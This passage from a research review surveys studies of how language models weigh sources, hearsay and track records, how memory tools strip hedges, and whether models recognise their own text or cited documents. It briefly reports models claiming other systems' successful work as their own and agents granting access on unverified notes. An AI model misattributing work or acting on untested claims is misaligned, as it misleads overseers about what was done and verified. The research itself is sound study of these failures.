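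Noise may explain at least some of the reversals. When Jhang repeated a prompt, the two small models run locally changed their answers by about 8 to 10 points on average. If hearsay brings the true movement closer to zero and the noise stays the same, more answers will land on the wrong side of zero by chance. Jhang did not rule out discounting as the mechanism. But noise of this size cannot explain the most striking cases. In an item about two college football players, the undermining sentence was that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B started at 80%, dropped to 0% when it had "learned" the players' age, and rose to 100% when someone had said it, apparently because it treated the remark as absurd.

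In another part of the experiment, models gave five estimates, each with a weight, instead of a single estimate. For GPT-6.1 Sol and four other configurations that Jhang ran through command-line tools, the estimates were 6% to 11% more spread out after hearsay than after the same sentence presented as something learned. The two small local models did not show this pattern. Jhang looked for it only after seeing the main results, so it is a lead for further work. It could mean that hearsay leaves the larger models less certain, as well as shifting their estimates less.

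### Tone and trust

A model may also respond to the style of a sentence that mentions a source, which can look like attention to evidence. Du, Wastl and colleagues (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, 2026) expressed 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways each. For that claim, they counted a model as persuaded only if it then agreed that London was the capital and denied that Paris was. Across 18 models with 1 to 30 billion weights, appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook") were among the most persuasive, while reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes") and weak wording ("might be") were among the least.

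Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were also among the most persuasive prompts, as was talking to the model as if to a child ("Okay sweetie"), though neither offers any evidence. Comparing only the World Factbook with the brother is therefore not enough to show that the models were weighing evidence, because the formality or confidence of the wording could have produced part of the difference. Larger models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions gave in less often overall.

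The Turkish experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek keeps the type of source constant and changes only how much people trust it. The 75 native speakers completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" or "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both sources are secondhand, so a strict rule about sources would call for the indirect ending *-miş* every time. Yet among answers with either ending, participants used the direct *-di* in 67.7% when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not. The effect held when the researchers compared only sentences with matching content.

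Ten language models completed 200 sentences of this kind. When they could fill the gap freely, only two shifted in the same direction as people by a statistically reliable amount. The clearer case was Gemma 3 27B, which used *-di* in 98.5% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 88.9% for untrusted ones. Orbita, a model adapted to Turkish, did the opposite, using *-di* more often for untrusted sources (81.5%) than for trusted ones (67.5%). The rest showed no reliable difference, and three of them gave either no usable answers or only *-di*.

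Part of this failure is a failure to follow instructions. Even Gemma 3 27B produced a usable ending for only 64.5% of the answers. When the prompt explicitly asked for the past tense, usable results rose to 96.0% and the trust effect rose to 13.4 points, close to the human difference of about 16. The models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most about 32 billion weights. The test measures trust, which is related to evidential status but not the same. For example, a municipal alert about the water may rest on a guess by the water company, while the lady next door may have checked by turning on her tap.

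### Swapping the track records of two observers

A record of how often a source has been right is a more informative sign of its reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether 13 models use such records in 500 invented scenarios. The scenarios involve disagreements about, for example, where an object is, who has it or when something will happen.

Suppose that two observers disagree about a parcel. One reports that it is on shelf A, and the other that it is on shelf B. The prompt says how often each observer's earlier reports agreed with a later trusted check. In one version, the shelf A observer was right in 7 of 8 cases and the shelf B observer in 4 of 8. In the other version, the two records change places and nothing else does. If HL stands for the version in which A's observer has the higher record, and LH for the version in which B's observer has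 it, the effect of the swap is

Δ = Pr(model chooses B | LH) − Pr(model chooses B | HL)

A model that always sides with the better record never chooses B in the HL version and always chooses B in the LH version, so its Δ is 100 percentage points. A Δ of zero means the records make no difference. A model with that score might always choose shelf A, always choose the report it read last, or choose at random.

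In separate calls, Zhang and colleagues asked the models which observer had the better record, which helps to tell whether a model ignored the records or failed to understand them. They also measured the effects of other signs in the same way. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Recognition is the percentage of times a model correctly identified the better record. The other columns give the size of each change in percentage points, regardless of direction.

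| Model | Recognition | Swapped records | Independent reports | Order in the text | Time of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 58.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 | 87.0 |
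| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 99.8 |

All seven models could say which observer had been more reliable, but they ranged from never acting on that information to always acting on it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records never changed its overall choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better record every time and switched sides whenever the records were swapped. The two models would have scored nearly the same on a test that asked only about the observers' reliability.

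Occasional misreading does not explain the gap. Qwen3.5-27B answered both questions about the records correctly in most scenarios, and the effect of the swap was still 0.7 points in those scenarios alone. However, the model read the records less accurately than its recognition score suggests. It recovered both exact counts only 54.5% of the time and never recognised when the two observers had equal records.

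Whether a model should switch sides depends on the rest of the scenario. An observer who is right half the time about two possible shelves provides no information. So if nothing else favours either shelf, the odds are 7 to 1 that the observer who is right in 7 of 8 cases is correct, and anyone forced to choose should always follow that observer. Zhang and colleagues don't score these choices as right or wrong, and warn that a larger response to a sign of reliability doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A model that always followed the observer with the better record, even against much stronger evidence from the current case, would also get 100 points.

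The order of the reports in the text should not matter once the times of the events are clear, but it shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, more than sixty times as much as the observers' records did. The order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices.

When the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question, the differences nearly disappeared, and all seven models in the table answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. So the models can use a test result that gives the answer, but they have difficulty when the prompt describes only how good the evidence is and they have to work out what follows from that.

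### Copies and repeated claims

The theory leaves open whether models discount copied reports, a question the table's column on independent reports helps answer. Zhang and colleagues added reports one step at a time. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the choice by 2.0 points, and having a second person pass on the same observation changed it by 5.7 points. When the second person's report came from a separate observation, the choice changed by a further 58.7 points, so the model was evidently not just counting how many people made the report. The corresponding effect of a separate observation was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

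GPT-6 Sol's 42.3 points and the 0.7 in the table come from different versions of the same scenarios. In the versions behind the 0.7, the researchers varied independence together with the observers' records and the quality of the current evidence, and independence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's answers. A model can therefore use a distinction in one arrangement of the evidence and ignore it in another, which a single score for "use of independence" would not show.

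Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, report a much less reassuring result. They gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or organisation and asked which value was right. Because the subject was fictional, the models had nothing in their weights to go on. The researchers compared the probability of an answer with and without named sources:

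source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs B, its preference for the agency is 20 points. All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse these preferences.

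The two studies may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues stated in their scenarios which reports came from the same observation. Schuster and colleagues also used older models, including some with only 3 or 4 billion weights. A model may be able to discount a report that the prompt identifies as a copy and still be swayed by mere repetition. Fetched web pages seldom show which of them copied the others. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning method removed up to 79.2% of the repetition bias while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

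### Making models use what they recognise

Zhang and colleagues next tried to get three Qwen models to act on the observers' records by changing the prompt, without adding new evidence. One version restated the relevant facts in prose after the original text. Another set out the same facts in a structured record, grouped by source. A third combined the structured record with a general rule for weighing evidence, without hinting at the answer. For comparison, they appended irrelevant material of similar length.

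Restating the facts raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. The models could already find these facts, so restating them only made them more prominent when the model had to choose. The structured format added little, with effects of about 25 and 18 points. The rule for weighing evidence raised the effects to 64.4 and 65.0 points. This suggests that a tidy table of sources may improve a prompt less than an explanation of how to use it.

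These gains do not show that the models acquired a lasting habit of weighing track records. A model that follows a rule in its prompt may only be following instructions, just as the models tested by Nguyen and Salim stopped fact-checking when told to. Even with the rule, the effect of track records remained well short of 100 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it never exceeded 0.6 points in any version, although the rule made the model respond more to independent observations (58.2 points, up from 36.2). Strengthening the influence of one sign can also weaken that of another. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule lowered the influence of event times by 11.8 points compared with the structured record alone.

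The irrelevant material turned out to be useful as a control. On its own, it cut the effect of text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B. Without this comparison, the researchers would have credited the restated facts with an improvement that any extra text might have brought about. (Restating the facts did reduce the effect further, to 6.6 and 3.3 points.)

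### Real sources and missing labels

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers wrote the signs of reliability into the prompt. They gave exact track records, invented the observers, and specified who had passed on whose report. This let them change one thing at a time, but real documents rarely include such information. Someone reading a newspaper article has to judge the newspaper from what they already know about it, and often has to guess whether the reporter checked the claim.

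Models' general credibility ratings of sources predict their behaviour imperfectly. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but significantly stronger. In 38, it favoured the other source. The history swap showed a similar gap between judging a source and using that judgement, although here neither source is objectively better.

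The same models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An account can gain followers without checking anything, though popularity may correlate with reliability. Jhang describes a large study by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. If that result holds generally, models would tend to mistake widely endorsed claims for well-tested ones.

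When the sources are real news outlets, models may also associate reliability with an outlet's politics. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess their reliability. The models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning outlets as reliable. GPT-4o mini misclassified 33% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable. NewsGuard's ratings are expert opinions, so a mismatch is not always the model's error, but the consistent political tilt suggests that the models used politics as a shortcut for judging reliability.

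Most models in the invented conflicts also failed to hold back when the evidence could not settle the matter. In a further test, Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an answer. When no sources were named, its average probability was 0.2% for OLMo-2 7B and 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, and it was below 50% for most models. Naming the sources usually made little difference, even though a government register and an anonymous account give quite different grounds for an answer.

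Even if a model judged every outlet correctly, it could not use a source's name to separate that source's measurements from its guesses. The same is true of web addresses in pretraining. None of these experiments varied whether a claim had been tested while keeping its source, wording and tone the same. That comparison would come closest to isolating the effect of evidential status.

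## Memory and activation studies: can models tell where their information came from?

When a prompt names the source of a claim, the model only has to read the label. Without a label, it has to recover the source from the conversation, stored notes or its own *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Telling the user's words from the model's own

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a test that psychologists use on people. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of related words and had to copy the second one. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to generate a second. It then had to classify the second word as supplied or self-generated and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. Both kinds of word therefore appeared in the model's replies, but only the supplied ones also appeared in the user's messages.

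When asked right after each pair, the models made no errors on their own words but were less reliable on supplied ones, often because they had miscopied them. If a model is given "doctor, nurse" and writes "hospital", it has in effect produced its own word, so the question of where the word came from no longer has a clear answer.

In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before the first question about sources. Although this delay consisted only of other turns in the same conversation, accuracy dropped to 47.6% on words the models had produced themselves but averaged 66.4% on words they had been given.

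Much of that gap reflects a habit of answering "supplied". In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed every one of its own words to the user. Ranjan and colleagues therefore also calculated a measure that allows for such habits:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of its own words that the model calls its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that answers "supplied" 80% of the time, whatever the word, has a d′ of 0. Without feedback, most of the models were close to 0. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with about 2.0 after the shorter lists and 1.6 after the longer ones. (An unbiased model with a d′ of 2 would be right about 84% of the time.)

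Ranjan and colleagues see a parallel with people, who remember perceived items in richer detail. The d′ values give little support for this, because most of the models didn't tell the two kinds of word apart at all. The similarity is clearer in the errors. When people mistake the source, they tend, like the models, to take their own words for perceived ones.

In half of the runs, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right. This feedback raised accuracy on self-produced words from 38.5% to 56.7% but lowered accuracy on supplied words from 76.3% to 56.5%. Across the six models, the average of the two hardly changed, so feedback mainly shifted which answer the models favoured. It also made them miscopy supplied words more often.

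Models reacted very differently to feedback. On the shorter lists, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's d′ to 2.28, but the model became more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, with an AUC of 0.34. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it was wrong more often than chance. Reversing its answers would have made about two-thirds of them correct, so the model had some information about the source but attached it to the wrong label.

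The study tested open models from 2024 and 2025, which were well behind the frontier when it appeared in July 2026. A stronger model might look back through the conversation to check who wrote what. Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default limit on context length. If a long conversation exceeded it, the earliest turns would have dropped out, and the model could not have looked them up.

Even a perfect score at telling its own words from the user's would not show that a model tracks whether a claim was tested, because either speaker may be reporting a measurement or guessing.

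### Notes that lose their hedges

An agent that works for weeks cannot keep every conversation in its context. Memory software such as mem0 and LangMem therefore uses a language model to extract "facts" from each conversation and store them for later sessions. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that this step can turn a hedged remark into an unqualified statement.

In one experiment, a user mentioned that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator, which was true at the time. Her access was later reduced to "viewer". When the same session included the correction, both products, mem0 and LangMem, updated their notes, and an agent that controlled access granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, the notes still stated flatly that Alice had been promoted, and the agent granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Neither product could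 have recorded a correction it never received, but a note that kept the user's tentative wording would have given the agent a reason to check.

Kwon next put differently worded notes directly into the prompts of five models. Every note falsely described Alice as an administrator. The table shows the percentage of requests each model granted.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
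|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, citing the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

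Kwon concludes that the agents responded to how confidently a claim was worded and not to its source. The table supports the point about wording better than the point about source. The mix of requests fixed the maximum at 81%, and the bare statement already reached it, so citing an official system could not have raised the figure. The comparison with "a user states" is more informative, because that wording should have made the models more careful but did so clearly only for Haiku.

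The word "reportedly", one of the few evidentials in English, gives a cleaner test because it marks a source without expressing much doubt. Four of the five models granted 81% of requests when Alice was "reportedly" an admin, the same share as when the prompt simply stated that she was one. Llama granted 68%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, granted almost no requests on hearsay, so this weakness may be fading.

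The models' written reasons suggest two different failures. When GPT-4o mini and Llama granted a request based on a claim hedged with "reportedly", they never discussed the hedge. Claude Sonnet pointed out that nobody had verified the clearance in 18 of the 19 cases where it granted such a request. Like many of the models in the prompting experiments, it recognised that the evidence was weak but didn't act on that.

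Adding a warning label to the note helped some models much more than others. In a related test, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests when the note had no label. A label describing the note as an old, unreconciled record reduced this to 18% for Sonnet and 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. The label also made some models hesitate over correct notes. When a correct note carried the label, Haiku declined to decide and passed the request on 74% of the time. Kwon suggests that a confident sentence still sounds confident with a label beside it, whereas "never verified" works when it is part of the claim itself.

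Explicitly telling the models not to trust the note stopped nearly all the wrong decisions, but only because they then passed on every request, including those where the note was correct. This was reasonable, since they had no other information. When Kwon also gave three models a directory listing Alice's real clearance, they could test the note against it, and they decided every case correctly.

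The scenarios are small and artificial. Each percentage is based on fewer than a hundred decisions, and the directory was always right. The results show that hedges can disappear and that this can change decisions, but not how often it happens in practice.

### What a probe can find

The studies so far looked only at what models wrote. Researchers can also look for information about sources in a model's activations. Each layer of a model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on such lists. To build one, researchers run the model on statements whose labels they know, record the list **h** for each, and choose weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

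**w** · **h** + *b*

is positive for statements with one label and negative for the rest. They then test the probe on new statements.

If a probe can separate tested claims from untested ones, the model's activations differ between the two groups, but the difference may have little to do with whether the claims were tested. A probe trained on tested claims about famous compounds and untested claims about obscure ones could succeed by detecting how famous the compound is. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

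### Recalling a document or reading it

Suppose a model fetches an encyclopedia article that was also in its training data. Its summary may come from the article in front of it or from its weights, and the wording may be the same either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the activations. They ran each model twice, with and without the document, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each chosen layer ℓ they then calculated

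shift = (**h** with document − **h** without document) · **v**

where **v** is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier used the shifts to separate documents that the model had probably seen in training from documents it probably had not.

The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Methods that used only the probabilities the model assigned to the document's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Providing a document therefore seems to change a model's activations differently when the document is familiar.

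That does not yet amount to detecting recall. Nobody knew which source the model had used for any given answer, and a model can read even a familiar document closely. Yu and colleagues state that the method does not certify the source of an individual answer. To test whether it can identify the source, researchers would need cases in which they had forced the model to rely on one source or the other.

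The classifier may be detecting a page's age as well as its familiarity. In the main experiment, Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 counted as seen, and those from after February 2018 counted as unseen. But the models came out in 2024, and their developers had probably trained them on many of the newer pages too. Yu and colleagues showed that differences in topic explain little of the result, but matching topics does not remove differences in age. On another dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where that dataset's documents came from, though a classifier that relied on age might fail there too.

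Yu and colleagues also added random noise to selected layers, which made the classifier less accurate. This helps locate the information, but they would have had to measure the noise's effect on the model's answers to learn whether the model uses that information.

Researchers can also ask a model whether it favors memory or context. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did this with prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as one presenting Rome as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the model's activations represented each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from worked examples. They took its successes as evidence that it could inspect its own beliefs.

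In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a simpler explanation for the models' success. They trained probes on the models' initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them in context. The probes classified 50% to 57% of cases correctly, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. The models could therefore have succeeded without inspecting anything, perhaps by judging how common the names were.

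### Facts, fiction and invented names

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared how sixteen open models represent different kinds of statement. Some statements were true ("The city of Surat is located in India") and some were false. Others came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. The rest used invented names that the models should never have encountered, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

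In the activations, the invented statements lay close to the true and false ones, while fiction formed a separate group. Spelling explains part of this, because the invented names used letter combinations much like those of real names. But it doesn't explain all of it, because fiction differed most from fact in spelling among the word definitions, where the two were closest in the activations.

Dies and colleagues then trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else and tested how easily its boundary moved. They relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true. They did the same with fiction and with random numbers in place of activations. The table gives these losses as a percentage of all true test statements.

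| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| Fiction | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Random numbers | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Invented statements were the most disruptive in all three subjects, but the striking figure comes from word definitions alone. For cities, they were hardly more disruptive than random numbers. Every subject also had more invented statements than fictional ones, which may have helped the invented statements move the boundary further.

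A prompting version used 100 statements of each kind. Dies and colleagues put them in front of a question about whether a true statement was correct. After invented statements, the models withdrew their earlier judgement on 21% to 36% of the true statements, depending on the subject, compared with 18% to 26% after fiction. The order is the same but the gap is smaller. The researchers had no comparison with 100 ordinary facts, so some of the change may come from placing any long list in front of the question. (Zhang and colleagues had found that irrelevant text alone can change a model's choices considerably.)

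Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity, since the models learned in training what sort of place Bikini Bottom is. If they are right, the separate group contains known fiction, and newly invented claims fall outside it. That would make self-generated claims harder to detect, since a made-up melting point for an obscure compound also looks like an ordinary fact. However, researchers wrote all these statements, and a model's activations might differ when it invents a claim itself. The study also puts all true statements in one category, so it cannot show whether activations differ between measured facts and facts that people merely agree on.

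### Words placed in a model's mouth

*Prefilling* means writing the beginning of a model's reply, which the model then continues. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, used prefilling to study whether Claude models recognise words they did not choose. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

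A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out whether "bread" was a likely reply. Or it could draw on activations from before the reply, which reflect what it was about to say. To distinguish the two, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with "bread" and added it while the model was processing the sentence, without changing the text of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why.

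Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word had less effect, and adding the right pattern after the prefilled word did not work. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it more weakly.

Changing the activations changed the answer, which is better evidence that the model uses them than a successful probe would be. The activations apparently carry information about whether a word fits what the model was about to say. But a model may be just as likely to say "122" when it is guessing as when it has recalled a measurement. Lindsey also warns that abilities of this kind are highly unreliable and that the procedure is unlike anything that happens in normal use.

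Outside researchers cannot alter Claude's activations, and most follow-up studies repeat a different experiment by Lindsey, which tests whether a model can notice and name a concept injected into its activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, although it tested only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that large open models can notice that something is wrong but cannot reliably name the injected concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the signal that a concept was injected appears in the middle layers and weakens before it reaches the output.

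Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, so both may have been responding to anything unusual.

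*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) is closer to the "bread" experiment. According to its subtitle, models recognise their own generations after fine-tuning. In the paper's prefilling tests, the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its response, and asked it to judge whether this had happened. Their instructions told the model to look for abrupt changes of style, so it could have answered correctly from style alone.

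Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether newer models recognize their own text, without altering the models' activations. They chose questions of taste, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reply, its reasoning or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written that text. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9% to 35% of the inserted text, depending on where it was placed, and never denied writing its own. With the most helpful instructions, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning as not its own.

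Models often returned to their usual preference without disowning the planted reasoning, and the two behaviours were almost unrelated across models (correlation of 0.08). Rewriting the planted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. Claude models appear to judge authorship largely by style, much as people infer the source of a memory from what the memory is like.

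Other clues can mislead models. On records of software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. The bias towards success is more worrying for tracking whether a claim was tested or only read, because a model that takes credit for successful work may also claim tests that another system ran.

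### Familiarity, authorship and testing

None of these studies compared tested claims with untested ones that were otherwise alike. Suppose one agent measures a melting point and writes "measured 122 °C" in its notes, while another guesses and writes "probably 122 °C". Both agents wrote their own notes, the figure is equally familiar to both, and neither note is fiction, so a detector of authorship, familiarity or fiction would give the same result for both. If memory software then drops "measured" and "probably", the stored text will be identical too.

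Such detectors could still help narrow down where a claim came from. If a model can tell that a figure first appeared in its own reply, and the log contains no measurement or source for it, the figure is more likely to be a guess, though most of the evidence for this comes from the log. Facts stored in the weights have no such log, so researchers would have to look for a trace of testing in the activations.

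To search convincingly for a trace in the model of whether a claim was measured, researchers would need measured and unmeasured claims that are equally common, plausible and confidently worded. A probe that separated them would show that the trace exists. Researchers would then have to alter the trace and see whether the model described its evidence differently. This is difficult with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly which texts they learned a given fact from, so some researchers implant claims through training and probe for those instead.

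## Training experiments: teaching models to name the document a fact came from

When researchers continue a model's training on documents they have chosen or written, they know where each fact appeared. They can label each document and test whether the model learns to give the right label for each fact. These labels are more specific than the web addresses in Gao and colleagues' pretraining experiment, which identified only a site.

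### Source-aware training

The method comes from Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They inserted a unique identifier into each document and continued pretraining an existing model on the tagged documents. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of the documents and end each answer with the supporting document's identifier. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half. The model had seen those documents and their identifiers in pretraining but had never practised citing them, so it could not succeed by repeating answers from fine-tuning.

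Each of the 100,000 documents mixed facts from the biographies of two to four invented people, and each fact appeared in only one document. One document contains eight facts, including that Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX, Isaiah Brown studied graphic design, Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, is made up of the first three letters of each surname in random order. If someone asks where Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and then give bro-goo-aus-joh.

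The training objective has two parts. Continued pretraining adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise

Σ log P(x̂; θ)

over all documents, where x̂ is the text of a document with its identifier inserted. This is ordinary next-token prediction, so the model learns the identifier like any other text. Fine-tuning then maximises

Σ [log P(*r* | *z*; θ) + log P(*c* | *r*, *z*; θ)]

where *z* is the question, *r* the right answer and *c* the identifier. The first term rewards the answer, and the second rewards the citation, given the question and the answer. The model therefore names a source for an answer it has already written, and nothing in the objective requires it to have drawn on that document when answering.

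Khalifa and colleagues used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The identifier's position mattered a great deal. When it appeared only once, at the start or the end of a document, the model could hardly cite any documents from the second half. They suggest that putting the identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, but a question gives it only one fact.

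Two arrangements worked. In one, the identifier followed every sentence, which raised the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the other, the identifier appeared only at the end of the document, and the model learned to answer the question and then recite the rest of the document until it reached the identifier. This harmed the model less but made every answer longer.

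With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the questions about the second half correctly, and its top citation was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. When the researchers replaced the name-based identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, the model answered 95.9% correctly, but its top citation was right for only 39.8% of those correct answers.

The lower figure, 39.8% with random numbers as identifiers, is the better measure of source memory, because a surname in the question reveals part of a name-based identifier. It is still far above chance with 100,000 documents to choose from. Khalifa and colleagues checked whether the model was merely matching surnames. For pairs of questions about people with the same surname, its lists of the ten most likely identifiers had an average overlap of only 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists. This rules out simple matching, but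 the surname may still have narrowed the choice. In the two examples they print, both about people called West, five of the six identifiers contain "wes".

The model also had to cite a document after every answer, because the researchers supplied the start of a document identifier and let the model complete only identifiers that belonged to real documents. If it had made up an employer for Lora Johnston, it would still have cited a real document. The researchers scored citations only for correct answers, so the results don't show whether the model could recognise a claim with no source.

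The method also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. If the order never changes, the model can learn to predict an identifier from a familiar sequence of sentences without linking the identifier to any one sentence. Shuffling changes the sentences around each fact but keeps the fact and its identifier together. Copying facts into other, randomly chosen documents improved the answers but not the citations, presumably because it tied the same fact to several identifiers.

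### Real documents and active indexing

Real documents are longer than these biographies and state their facts in less regular ways. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen. They identified documents by title and had a language model write new titles where the originals were missing or duplicated. Some questions require one fact with one citation, and others require a long answer with a citation for each claim.

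*Passive indexing*, which adds the document's title at the end of each stretch of text, achieved little, and repeating the title after every fact was not much better. A question about a real document may paraphrase a fact or combine several from different pages, so the model has to do more than complete a familiar sentence.

Their alternative, *active indexing*, adds training text written by another language model. *Forward augmentation* goes from the title to the facts. For a chemistry handbook, the added text might be a question about the temperature at which benzoic acid melts according to that handbook, followed by a detailed answer. *Backward augmentation* goes from facts to titles. It combines a passage with two to four related passages from other documents and adds a question that draws on several of them, with an answer that gives the right title after each statement. The two kinds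 of text total 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the original documents.

The table shows citation precision, the percentage of citations that were right, for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

| Training before fine-tuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end (passive) | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
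| Title after every fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward augmentation | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward augmentation | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both (active) | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

The largest gain over passive indexing was 30.2 points, for scientific papers. In Llama 3.1 8B, precision on these papers rose even more, from 3.6% to 39.3%. Most citations were still wrong, but in a separate test on the invented documents, precision kept rising as the researchers added synthetic text, up to 16 times the amount of original text.

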